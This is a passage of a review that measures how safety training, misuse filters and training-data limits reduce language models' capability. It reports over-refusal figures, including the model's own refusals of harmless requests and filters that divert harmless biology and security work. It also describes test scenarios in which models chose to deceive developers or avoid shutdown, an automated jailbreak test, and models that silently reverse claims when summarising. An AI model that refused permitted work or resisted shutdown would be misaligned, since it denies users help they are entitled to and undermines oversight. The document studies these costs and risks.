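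However, the projection does not remove the trade-off entirely. Recording inputs from 2,000 examples instead of 500 preserved more of the model's skills but left it less safe, because protecting more inputs leaves fewer permissible updates. In the toy layer, if the developer also wanted to protect history questions, which arrive as (1, 2), any change to the two weights would alter some ordinary output, so safety training could not change the weights at all.

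There is also no such guarantee for skills that the recorded examples do not exercise. Harmless questions that sound dangerous are an obvious gap, since they probably produce inputs much like those of dangerous questions. None of the study's 14 main benchmarks tests whether the model refuses such harmless questions.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes a related method that uses small sets of general tasks to estimate which directions of change in the weights would most affect performance on those tasks, then removes those directions from each safety update. The table compares this method with the two older remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

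| Version of the model | Safety (StrongReject) | Following instructions (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| Merged with the original model | 73.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 |
| General data mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 |
| Gradient projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 |

Merging and mixing recovered some of the ability to follow instructions, but both lowered safety by about 22 points. Gradient projection recovered almost all of that ability with no loss of safety, although the MMLU score fell by about twice as much as under ordinary safety training. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, instruction following fell by nearly 10 points with gradient projection and by 24 points without it. According to the paper, conflicting updates are only one cause of the lost capability, and others include poor data,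 poorly set refusals and the sensitivity of benchmarks.

### Training safety and reasoning together

Sun and colleagues report that their safety training method, SAVeR², caused almost no loss in average capability in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The method uses reinforcement learning on harmful questions and ordinary reasoning problems together. It grades each response to a harmful question on whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether the response contains anything harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers something useful besides a refusal.

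At each step, SAVeR² compares the update that would improve safety, g<sub>s</sub>, with the one that would improve reasoning, g<sub>r</sub>. If they don't conflict, it leaves the safety update alone. If they do, it changes the safety update to

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

where ⟨g<sub>s</sub>, g<sub>r</sub>⟩ is the inner product, which is negative when the two conflict. For example, if safety calls for the update (3, 1) and reasoning calls for (−1, 1), the inner product is −2 and the safety update becomes (2, 2). For small steps, the new update neither helps nor harms reasoning.

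Average scores on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for the seven-billion model and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for the 14-billion model. The seven-billion model's average safety score rose from 44 to 93. For the largest model, DeepSeek-R1, Sun and colleagues report only one capability test, MMLU, on which its score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

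Some individual scores changed more than these averages. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the seven-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The comparison also favours the method, because SAVeR² gives the model extra practice in mathematics and coding that the original lacked. When Sun and colleagues left that practice out, the LiveCodeBench score fell further, to 30.1. The practice may be offsetting a loss from the safety training, so a fairer baseline would be a model with the same practice and no safety training. A developer who cared only about capability could train that model instead.

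The same model also refused 22% of harmless questions across three tests of over-refusal, up from 5%, even though its training included examples meant to prevent such refusals. When trained without those examples, it refused 48%.

Sun and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned on STAR-1, one of the datasets that Xie and colleagues used. It scored an average of four points lower than its seven-billion-parameter starting model, while Xie and colleagues found a 17-point loss with the same dataset. The two teams used different starting models and tests, so there is no single figure for how much fine-tuning on a safety dataset lowers a model's scores.

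### Teaching good behaviour from the start

Safety training usually comes last, so it could weaken skills the model has already learned. *Alignment Pretraining* describes an attempt to start earlier, in which researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some versions, they added synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. These made up about 1% of the total.

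They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the extra documents. On scenarios that the documents didn't cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect random choice as much as a tendency toward misaligned actions. The difference persisted after both models went through the same later training, with rates of 34% and 9% when they were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

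Average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were present throughout training, and to 47% when the researchers added them only near the end. Some individual scores again fell by more than the average. Scores on a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55% with documents throughout, and MMLU scores fell from 53% to 47% with documents only near the end.

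Some of these changes may be due to chance, because training runs that differ only in their random starting point also produce different scores. Each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, which was too long for the researchers to repeat the runs and measure this variation. They also note that other researchers had tuned the ordinary training text to do well on several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores.

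### Losses that benchmarks miss

A safety-trained model can keep its benchmark scores and still become less useful. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how models summarize documents that make false or offensive claims. A faithful summary reports the claim, perhaps with a separate note that it is wrong. Some models instead soften the claim or attribute the opposite claim to the document. A researcher who relied on such summaries to collect health misinformation for study would get false records.

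One study tested 22 model versions on 940 pairs of documents written to be identical except for the central claim. In each pair, one claim agreed with what models generally accept and the other contradicted it. All 22 were less likely to summarise the contradicting document faithfully, by 4 to 32 percentage points. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which summarised only two thirds of those documents faithfully.

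In another model, Tulu 3 70B, the problem seems to begin with direct preference optimization (DPO). After supervised fine-tuning, the model was faithful to 91% of contradicting documents on safety topics. After DPO, it was faithful to 36% and silently reversed the claim in 47%. These documents imitated reports from large institutions, though. With real social media posts about health, silent reversals almost disappeared, and the models mostly weakened the claim instead.

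To test whether the safety data caused the gap, Zahraei and colleagues retrained a smaller model without them. The gap after DPO shrank by 7.5 points on safety topics, but only from 21.8 to 20.2 over all topics. So the safety data cause part of the gap, and much of the rest comes from other parts of the training.

Yoon and colleagues found a less obvious loss in the quality of answers. On two of their three sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous, safety-trained models refused barely more often than versions with the refusal tendency removed. Yet a judge often preferred the modified versions' answers, mostly because they covered more and gave more practical steps. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, this loss was greater in the other languages tested than in English, even though both models' developers had emphasized support for many languages.

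Safety training could also harm a model in ways that don't change its score on ordinary benchmarks. It could make the model's stories or suggestions more alike, which a test that grades one answer per question cannot detect. It could also worsen calibration, meaning how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which a count of right answers does not measure.

### From small open models to the leading ones

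Most of these studies used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues' results give a reason to expect smaller capability losses in larger models. DeepSeek-R1, the only very large model here, lost little, but that result comes from a single capability test and is weak evidence.

The order of training also differs, because Huang and colleagues took a finished reasoning model and then trained it only on safety examples. They note that DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a final stage that improves helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. Mixing the data this way should reduce forgetting, so the 30.9-point loss is more useful as evidence of the risk of training on safety examples alone than as an estimate of how much capability leading companies give up.

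The starting models can cause an error in the opposite direction. Niu and colleagues began with Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. Their figures therefore measure the effect of extra safety training and leave out any capability lost in the developers' original training. Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. Llama's score on school mathematics problems rose from 75.4 to 76.4 with their method, but each score has an uncertainty of about 1.2 points. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 no longer separated the best models well, so a real loss could easily go unnoticed on many of them.

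The most useful evidence would be scores for a leading model and its helpful-only version on the same tests. Companies rarely publish these, and outsiders cannot produce them because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, removing the safety training requires access to the weights. Models are also usually trained on helpfulness and safety data together. Del Pinal and colleagues, for example, used 500 examples of each. If a model improves after such training, the improvement may come from the helpfulness examples.

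Yoon and colleagues isolated the effect of safety data by training two copies of a small Qwen model on the same 60,000 examples, then giving one copy 20,000 English safety examples and the other 20,000 ordinary ones. On harmless questions that sounded dangerous, the judge preferred the copy without safety data 58% of the time in English. In four other languages the average was 42%, probably because the English safety examples had little effect there. Nobody has published such a comparison for a leading model.

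### The case for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* claims that some safety methods make models more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human ratings, which researchers developed partly for safety and companies adopted because people found the resulting models much more useful. The essay points out that GPT-4 is safer and more useful than the raw model it came from. It also cites OpenAI's o1, which was better than earlier models at solving hard problems and at resisting attempts to get around its safety training.

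Zahraei and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they left the safety data out of their small model's training, its average score on capability tests was 59.5 instead of 67.4 after supervised fine-tuning, and 59.1 instead of 64.3 after DPO. Safety examples may have helped because they also teach a model to read a request carefully and write a clear answer. If nothing replaced them, the model trained without them had fewer examples to learn from, and ordinary examples might have helped as much or more. Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the safety examples with the same number of ordinary ones.

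The GPT-4 example has a similar weakness, because almost any training in conversation will make a raw model more useful. One reader of the essay objected that the right comparison is with a model trained only on helpfulness ratings, and doubted that leaving out harmlessness would reduce capability. The essay's defenders replied, correctly, that the training GPT-4 received does far more than stop a model from using rude words, but this does not show that the safety part caused the gain.

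Better reasoning has not always made models safer. In Huang and colleagues' results, reasoning training raised accuracy by 23 points but more than tripled the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully. Better reasoning may help a model apply safety rules, as the o1 results suggest, but only if its training includes those rules.

Another reader raised the question of money. Suppose a company can spend a million dollars either on safety training that raises a benchmark score by one point or on more mathematics training that raises it by three. The safety training has a tax of minus one by the usual subtraction, but the company would give up two points by choosing it, and so still has a commercial reason to choose the mathematics. The essay's answer is that some safety methods might be the cheapest way to gain a particular skill. Even a company with no interest in safety would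 then use them, and its model would gain the same points. A negative tax would therefore make safety training more common without giving careful companies an advantage over careless ones.

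## What do misuse filters and refusals cost the people who use a model?

Misuse filters don't change a model's weights, so they make it less useful only when they block something. How much less useful depends on how often that happens and on what the user gets instead.

The cleanest comparison is between Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which are the same model except that Fable has stricter filters. If they score differently on the same test, the cause is either Fable's extra filters or chance.

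### What happens to a flagged request

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it listed three areas that the model's classifiers cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model by training another one on its answers). The fallback model was the older Claude Opus 4.8.

The cybersecurity filter in version 5.1 works in two stages, according to Anthropic's system card of September 2026. A probe, a small detector that monitors the numbers inside the network as it processes text, screens all traffic. The system sends anything the probe marks as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model trained to recognise misuse, then uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation. This order saves computing power because the language model, which needs more of it than the probe, runs on only part of the traffic.

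In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically takes over flagged requests, but developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal unless they have switched on the fallback, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the version released in November 2026, says that most apps now send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to the newer Opus 5.

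### How often it happens

Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but outside testers ran into the filters more often. Artificial Analysis, which compares models, recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 refused 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, and about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks for AI agents. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

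These figures are compatible because a session is a whole conversation and a benchmark task is a single problem, and because benchmarks probably contain much more science than ordinary use does.

An average also doesn't show who is affected. Suppose 10,000 people use Fable equally often, and 400 of them are biologists. If the filters divert something in every biologist's session and nothing in anyone else's, 4% of all sessions are affected. That would fit Anthropic's figure, but the biologists would never complete a session using only the model they chose.

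Some programmers could be in the same position. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows Fable 5 with a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench. In that test, a model gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The exercise is harmless, but someone looking for a way to attack a program might also work from the compiled version, which may be why the filters reacted.

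### What the published scores measure

Testers had to choose how to score the tasks that Fable 5 didn't answer. Let r be the share of tasks that the filters divert and a the success rate on the rest. On the diverted tasks, let b be the fallback model's success rate and c the rate that Fable would have had if the filters had let it answer. There are then three possible scores:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{no filters:} \quad & (1-r)a + rc \\
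\text{filters with fallback:} \quad & (1-r)a + rb \\
\text{refusals scored as failures:} \quad & (1-r)a
\end{aligned}$$

The filters lower the score by r(c − b) for a user with the fallback and by rc for a user without it. But Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 publicly, so outside testers could not measure c. They could publish only the second and third scores. The difference between those is rb, the share of tasks that the fallback recovers, which doesn't show how much the filters lower the score.

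In an invented example, the filters divert 10% of tasks to a fallback model, which succeeds on 60% of them. Fable would have succeeded on 70% of those tasks, and it succeeds on 80% of the rest. The overall success rate would be 79% without filters, 78% with filters and the fallback, and 72% with filters and no fallback. A tester who published only the two scores with filters would report a gap of six points, although the filters lower the score by one point with the fallback and seven without it.

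Vals AI published scores for Fable 5 with the fallback and with refusals counted as failures. On the Vals Index, its overall measure, the scores were 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they were 93.18% and 55.56%, and counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

On nearly 38% of the GPQA questions, Fable refused and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered correctly. For a student using Anthropic's app, the filters lowered the score by at most 6.8 points, the gap between 93.18% and a perfect score. For a developer who had not switched on the fallback, they probably lowered it by 38 points or more, because Fable would presumably have done at least as well as Opus 4.8 on the questions it refused.

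For general work, the fallback seems to keep the loss in performance tiny. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) puts the model about five points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the Vals Index. If that lead were the same on diverted tasks, sending 8% of all tasks to Opus 4.8 would lower the score by 0.4 points. But Fable's lead may well be larger in the subjects that the filters cover.

In Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks where the filters had Opus 4.8 take over. The difference doesn't directly measure the loss from filtering, because the filters mostly diverted science tasks, which might be harder or easier than the rest for any model.

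Two other results suggest that the filters lowered Fable's score. On the tasks that Fable did alone, Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8%, seven points less than Fable. If Fable had kept that lead on the diverted tasks, it would have passed about 25% of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable did alone and 24.0% of all tasks, so the diverted tasks were apparently no harder for it. Fable trailed GPT-5.5 by one point on the tasks it did alone and by two points overall.

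This estimate is rough, partly because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. If the filters had diverted 35% of the scored tasks, Fable's overall pass rate should have been about 21%, but the evaluators reported 22.0%.

### Fable and Mythos on the same tasks

Anthropic can run both products on the same test, which avoids these problems. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and engineering design. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

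According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had put both products in one benchmark table. A footnote attributed the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards reacting to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, so by that account false alarms caused the whole loss.

Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to ten points. A gap of about five would matter to someone choosing a model. Claude Opus 5, which has looser filters, scored 52.3% on the same test, 8.6 points behind Mythos and 3.5 behind Fable, so the filters removed more than half of the stronger model's lead.

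In the previous generation the gap was about three points, with Mythos 5 at 45% and Fable 5 at 42%. It seems to have grown since, even though Anthropic says the 5.1 filters raise fewer false alarms than the first ones. The growth may be due to chance, but the performance lost to fallbacks, r(c − b), can also rise while r falls. If flagged requests keep going to the same old model while the main model improves, each diverted task loses more performance than before.

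For version 5.2, the product page lists scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks drawn from scientific research. The earlier models' scores on this test had standard errors of about four points, so the 0.7-point gap could easily be chance. The result also doesn't show that the five-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 has closed, because the tests are different. In cybersecurity and protein design, the page lists only Mythos's scores.

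In *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, then recalculated some scores, counting every task that used a fallback as a failure.

| Test | With fallback | Assisted tasks scored as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% |
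| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The six-point fall on Terminal-Bench 2.1 measures something different from Anthropic's 5.1 points, and on an older version of the test, so it doesn't confirm that figure. The fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks, and the two scores imply that 16 of those 23 succeeded. Even if Fable alone would have solved the other seven, the filters lowered its score by at most 2.6 points.

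The loss on SRE Bench could be much larger. The fallback models helped with 195 of its 262 tasks. Based on the two scores, about 32 of those 195 succeeded (16%), compared with 28 of the 67 that Fable did alone (42%). If Fable could also have passed 42% of the 195 tasks, the filters lowered its score by 19 percentage points. The true loss may be much smaller, since the tasks that set off a filter may also have been harder.

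The two legal tests each lost about a point. Legal research seldom involves hacking or dangerous germs, so these were probably false alarms too.

### Help withheld on purpose and by mistake

In offensive cybersecurity, the loss is deliberate and nearly complete. In a test that left out some of the Firefox browser's defences, Mythos 5.1 wrote working attack code for an old version in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Fable users get none of this ability, because the classifiers were triggered in every cybersecurity capability test that Anthropic ran. This leaves Fable 5.1 about as capable as Opus 4.8 at such work. On a benchmark, this intended loss would appear as a very large drop in performance.

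They also seem to withstand attacks. The security company Gray Swan had an automated attacker try to extract answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 "dual-use" ones, which have both harmful and legitimate uses. The attacker got useful information for two of the 200. That is reassuring, but people with good reasons to ask dual-use questions might get little help too.

Much harmless work is in areas that Anthropic blocks on purpose. The system card defines a false positive as a use "the classifier is not intended to block". At launch, Fable 5 diverted most biology and chemistry requests by design. A cancer researcher whose question went to Opus 4.8 got a weaker answer, but the diversion was not a false positive by this definition because the filter had worked as planned. The false positive rate can therefore be low even when the filter blocks a lot of harmless work, if the company draws the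 forbidden area widely.

Anthropic admitted this in the launch announcement, saying that it wanted to release Fable quickly "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It also gave an example of why legitimate and dangerous requests are hard to separate. Mythos 5 was good at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Researchers who use viruses to deliver gene therapy need that skill, but so would someone designing a dangerous virus, and a filter usually can't check who is asking.

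The announcement also gives some idea of what biologists lost. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. The judges worked for the company that made the model, but if they are even roughly right, the gap between Fable and its fallback is much wider in biology research than one would guess from the five-point difference on the Vals Index. Anthropic later changed the biology filter and says the change substantially reduced false positives.

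Security defenders are in a similar position, since repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. Anthropic tries to distinguish defenders from attackers by the material they have. Defenders usually have a program's source code, the readable form that programmers write, while attackers often have only the compiled version. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, but searches of compiled programs are blocked. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that some people have innocent reasons for the blocked work. For instance, a hospital might want to check an old device whose maker never released the source code.

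Fable 5.1 also blocked far fewer purely defensive tasks, such as patching known flaws or responding to a break-in, than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic measured this on real sessions with older models and used a language model to identify the purely defensive ones. That model applied Anthropic's policy, so a security team might classify more of its own blocked work as defensive than the model would.

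Anthropic's remedy for both professions is to check who the user is. At first only a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5, but by November Anthropic was taking applications through two verification programmes. Approved users avoid most of the loss. An independent researcher or a small charity with no security staff may find it harder to qualify, and a team under attack can't wait for an application to go through.

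### Costs that capability scores miss

A weaker answer does more harm if the user thinks it came from the stronger model. Anthropic promised at launch to tell users about every fallback. But its programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had written an answer.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after launch and brought it back in July. According to paddo, many users then insisted that it had become less intelligent. An outside testing company took a day to establish that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The September benchmark table, with its footnote, gave the first public figure for the loss. A user who knows about a switch can check the answer more carefully or ask a human expert, but one who doesn't may conclude that the problem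 is beyond current AI.

Even with full disclosure, a filtered model is hard to score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a test without the classifiers measures a product the public cannot use, while a test with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them.

Some customers had to give up privacy. To help it detect misuse spread over many requests, Anthropic required that everything users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 typed and received be stored for 30 days. It promised not to train new models on this data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, still declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, because doing so would have meant handing over its secret questions. A law firm or hospital that must not let outsiders keep its records would have faced the same problem on every request, including those that no filter flagged. Anthropic has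 since announced monitoring that runs on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, it lets eligible customers use Fable 5.2 without the storage rule.

The fallback also made Fable behave slightly worse on several measures in Anthropic's behavioural audit for version 5.1, because the models that took over were less well aligned. In the audit, an AI model put Fable and Mythos through about 720 simulated scenarios each, and another model scored their behaviour for signs such as deceiving users or helping with misuse. Fable ran with all its filters and its fallback models. Mythos ran without the cybersecurity filters or a fallback, so a classifier could stop a conversation but not hand it to another model.

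The system card notes in mitigation that a weaker model is also less able to help anyone do serious harm, and that at scores this low the audit mostly detects a willingness to give slight help. Mythos was slightly more willing to assist with forbidden hacking. But paddo reports, citing the same document, that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. A company that sends its most sensitive requests to an older model has to keep that model's safety training up to date too.

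### Refusals by the model itself

A model can also refuse without any filter, because of its training or its instructions. Anthropic tested this with the production filters off, using harmful requests and harmless but sensitive ones in seven languages. It ran each model first with no instructions, then with the system prompt (standing instructions) that it uses on its website.

| Model | Harmful requests answered harmfully: no instructions → website | Harmless requests refused: no instructions → website |
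|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% → 0.47% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% → 0.46% | 0.01% → 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% → 1.46% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% → 0.80% | 0.59% → 1.54% |

The website's instructions made all four models safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, the instructions prevented about 49 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests and caused about three refusals per 1,000 harmless ones.

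Harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones, so this tradeoff is less favorable than it sounds. If fewer than about one sensitive request in 15 is harmful, the instructions cause needless refusals more often than they prevent harmful answers. They could still be worthwhile, since a harmful answer may be much worse than a needless refusal. The benefit is also a little smaller than it looks, because the grading was deliberately strict. Many of the answers marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included practical details meant to make it safer.

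These refusal rates are far lower than the rates at which outside testers met the filters, so most of the harmless work blocked on Fable is probably blocked by the classifiers rather than by the model's own caution. Models can also irritate users in ways that refusal rates don't measure. In the behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 was more discouraging and moralising than Mythos 5.

Researchers have built tests for over-refusal. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. OR-Bench found that the models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

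An adapted version of OR-Bench is one of five tests in the Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that an index based only on refusals would give the highest score to a model that refused everything. The Safety Index therefore combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals.

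Choosing the weight is a moral judgement, like weighing missed cancers against false alarms. If refusing harmful requests counted for two thirds of the score and answering harmless ones for one third, a model that refuses 99% and answers 80% would get 92.7%, and so would a model that refuses 90% and answers 98%. People with harmless questions would find the second far more useful, since it turns away one in 50 of them instead of one in five. Anyone using such an index to choose a model needs to see the two rates separately.

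The index also covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the grading less controversial but leaves out many of the disputed areas, such as research on viruses, where Fable's users have lost the most. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their makers' own services but runs open models without separate filters, so the commercial models' scores may include the effect of filters that a company could change at any time.

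### Reducing over-refusal

Traditional safety training teaches a model to judge a request and then either help fully or refuse. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a training method that grades the answer instead. It rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules. If asked about a hazardous chemical reaction, the model might explain the principle and the dangers but leave out quantities and steps. OpenAI reported that this made the model both safer and more helpful than training it to refuse, especially on dual-use questions.

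Some of the loss may remain but have become harder to count, because a partial answer can leave out what a legitimate chemist needs without raising the refusal rate. Comparing answers side by side, as Yoon and colleagues did, would detect this loss.

Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are filters trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. An early prototype resisted attacks well but refused far too many harmless requests. The version Anthropic described in early 2025 added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic, but increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A provider has to absorb that cost or pass it on, so in principle every user pays for the filter, including those it never blocks.

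A second version, in early 2026, first screened exchanges with a probe that needed little compute, then ran a full classifier only on the suspicious ones. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, and Anthropic said it used one-fortieth of the compute needed to run a full classifier on everything. Fable's cybersecurity filter follows this design.

Yet Fable 5 switched to a weaker model in up to 5% of sessions. This rate counts sessions and the earlier one counts single requests, so they aren't directly comparable, but much of the increase probably comes from what Anthropic designed the filters to catch. The company's earlier biology filters covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Fable's original filters covered most of biology and chemistry, so even a classifier that made no mistakes would have sent the cancer researcher's question to the weaker model.

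## Do limits on training data, set for consent, privacy or safety, weaken a model?

A misuse filter blocks answers that the model could have given. A developer can also keep some text out of training, so that the model never learns from it. Developers usually do this because the text's owners have not agreed to its use, or because the text could help someone build a weapon. To protect privacy, a developer can instead keep the text but limit how much the model learns from any one piece of it.

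Some of these limits weaken a model much more than others. Models trained without blocked websites or text about dangerous biology have scored about the same on general tests as models trained on everything. Models trained only on openly licensed text score lower on some tests, and the best-known model trained under a strict privacy guarantee performs like ordinary models from about five years earlier.

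### Websites that turn crawlers away

AI companies collect much of their training text with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. A website's owner can request that crawlers stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, and many large publishers have done so since mid-2023.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a developer loses by respecting websites' blocks on AI crawlers. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and removed every page from a site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, even if the site had allowed crawling when the page was copied. This took out 8% of the tokens. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full collection and one from the reduced one. Only the data differed, so the model trained on the full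 collection is a close to ideal baseline.

The model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5% on ten general tests, and the other averaged 42.8%. The researchers then simulated a boycott by the whole news industry by removing 1,158 news publishers, which cut about another 4% of the tokens. The model trained on the remaining data averaged 42.6%.

This result is partly due to how little the models knew, since scores close to guessing have little room to fall. The models scored 20.8% and 20.2% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gets 20%, and both scored 32.0% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. The reduced collection did noticeably worsen performance on two kinds of factual question: facts from tables and lists, and claims altered to mislead a model.

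The reduced collection also weakened performance on medical questions. Fan and colleagues trained a model on that collection, then added back pages from blocked medical sites for the last part of training. With 1.7 trillion tokens of training in all, this raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a test of public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding back news, or mathematics and science, gave no consistent gain. But the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science, so the gain from medical sites may be partly due to the larger amount of text added.

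Blocking a site doesn't remove everything it published. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a New York Times article, compared with 0.267% in the reduced collection, largely because blogs and other sites had republished the articles. These copies help keep the performance loss small, but the model still learns from text whose publisher refused permission.

### Text whose owners have given permission

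An opt-out rule treats silence as consent. A stricter rule admits only text that is out of copyright or that its owner has released under an open licence. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of such text for *The Common Pile v0.1* from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books and computer code. They left out text whose licence forbids commercial use and sources whose licence labels they could not trust. They acknowledge that people who chose an open licence may not have had AI training in mind.

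To test the quality of this text, they trained several identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Training text | Average of seven tests | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus (an earlier, mostly open collection) | 37.6 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 27.0 |
| Common Pile, after filtering | 40.8 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.5 |
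| The Pile (unlicensed, varied sources) | 39.6 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 27.8 |
| FineWeb (unlicensed, carefully filtered web text) | 43.7 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 29.1 |

Whether training only on openly licensed text weakens a model depends on the dataset used for comparison. A model trained on the Common Pile scores 1.2 points higher than one trained on the Pile and 2.9 points lower than one trained on FineWeb. Most of the gap with FineWeb comes from two tests of everyday common sense: HellaSwag, which covers how ordinary scenes continue, and PIQA, which covers physical objects. Kandpal and colleagues cite research linking HellaSwag scores to tutorials, personal blogs, and text about hobbies and sports, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile. On MMLU, which tests textbook knowledge, the Common Pile model scored slightly higher than the FineWeb model.

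They also trained larger models, called Comma, with seven billion parameters. The version trained on one trillion tokens averaged 54.7% over 11 tests. Five models of the same size, trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, averaged between 48.6% and 54.5%. Comma was much better at programming and clearly worse on HellaSwag. The comparison may make open data look better than it is, because Comma is newer and its developers could use later training techniques.

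A bigger difficulty is the supply of openly licensed text. After quality filtering, the Common Pile holds about 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens at the ratio its developers report. They therefore had to repeat text, using some sources up to 16 times to train a two-trillion-token version of Comma. That version averaged 57.4%, while Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3%. Kandpal and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair because the training budgets are so different. But matching Qwen3's budget with openly licensed text would take nearly 80 times as much as the filtered Common Pile contains. Looser filtering would help a little, since the filters discarded most of the code.

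Switzerland's Apertus project applied similar principles to a full public release. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) present the model as both open and compliant. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and several of its developers also worked on the opt-out study. Apertus shows that public institutions can build such a model, but comparing it with a commercial one would not show how compliance affected performance, because the two would differ in much besides their data. Measuring that effect would require training a second Apertus without the limits.

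### Leaving out dangerous biology

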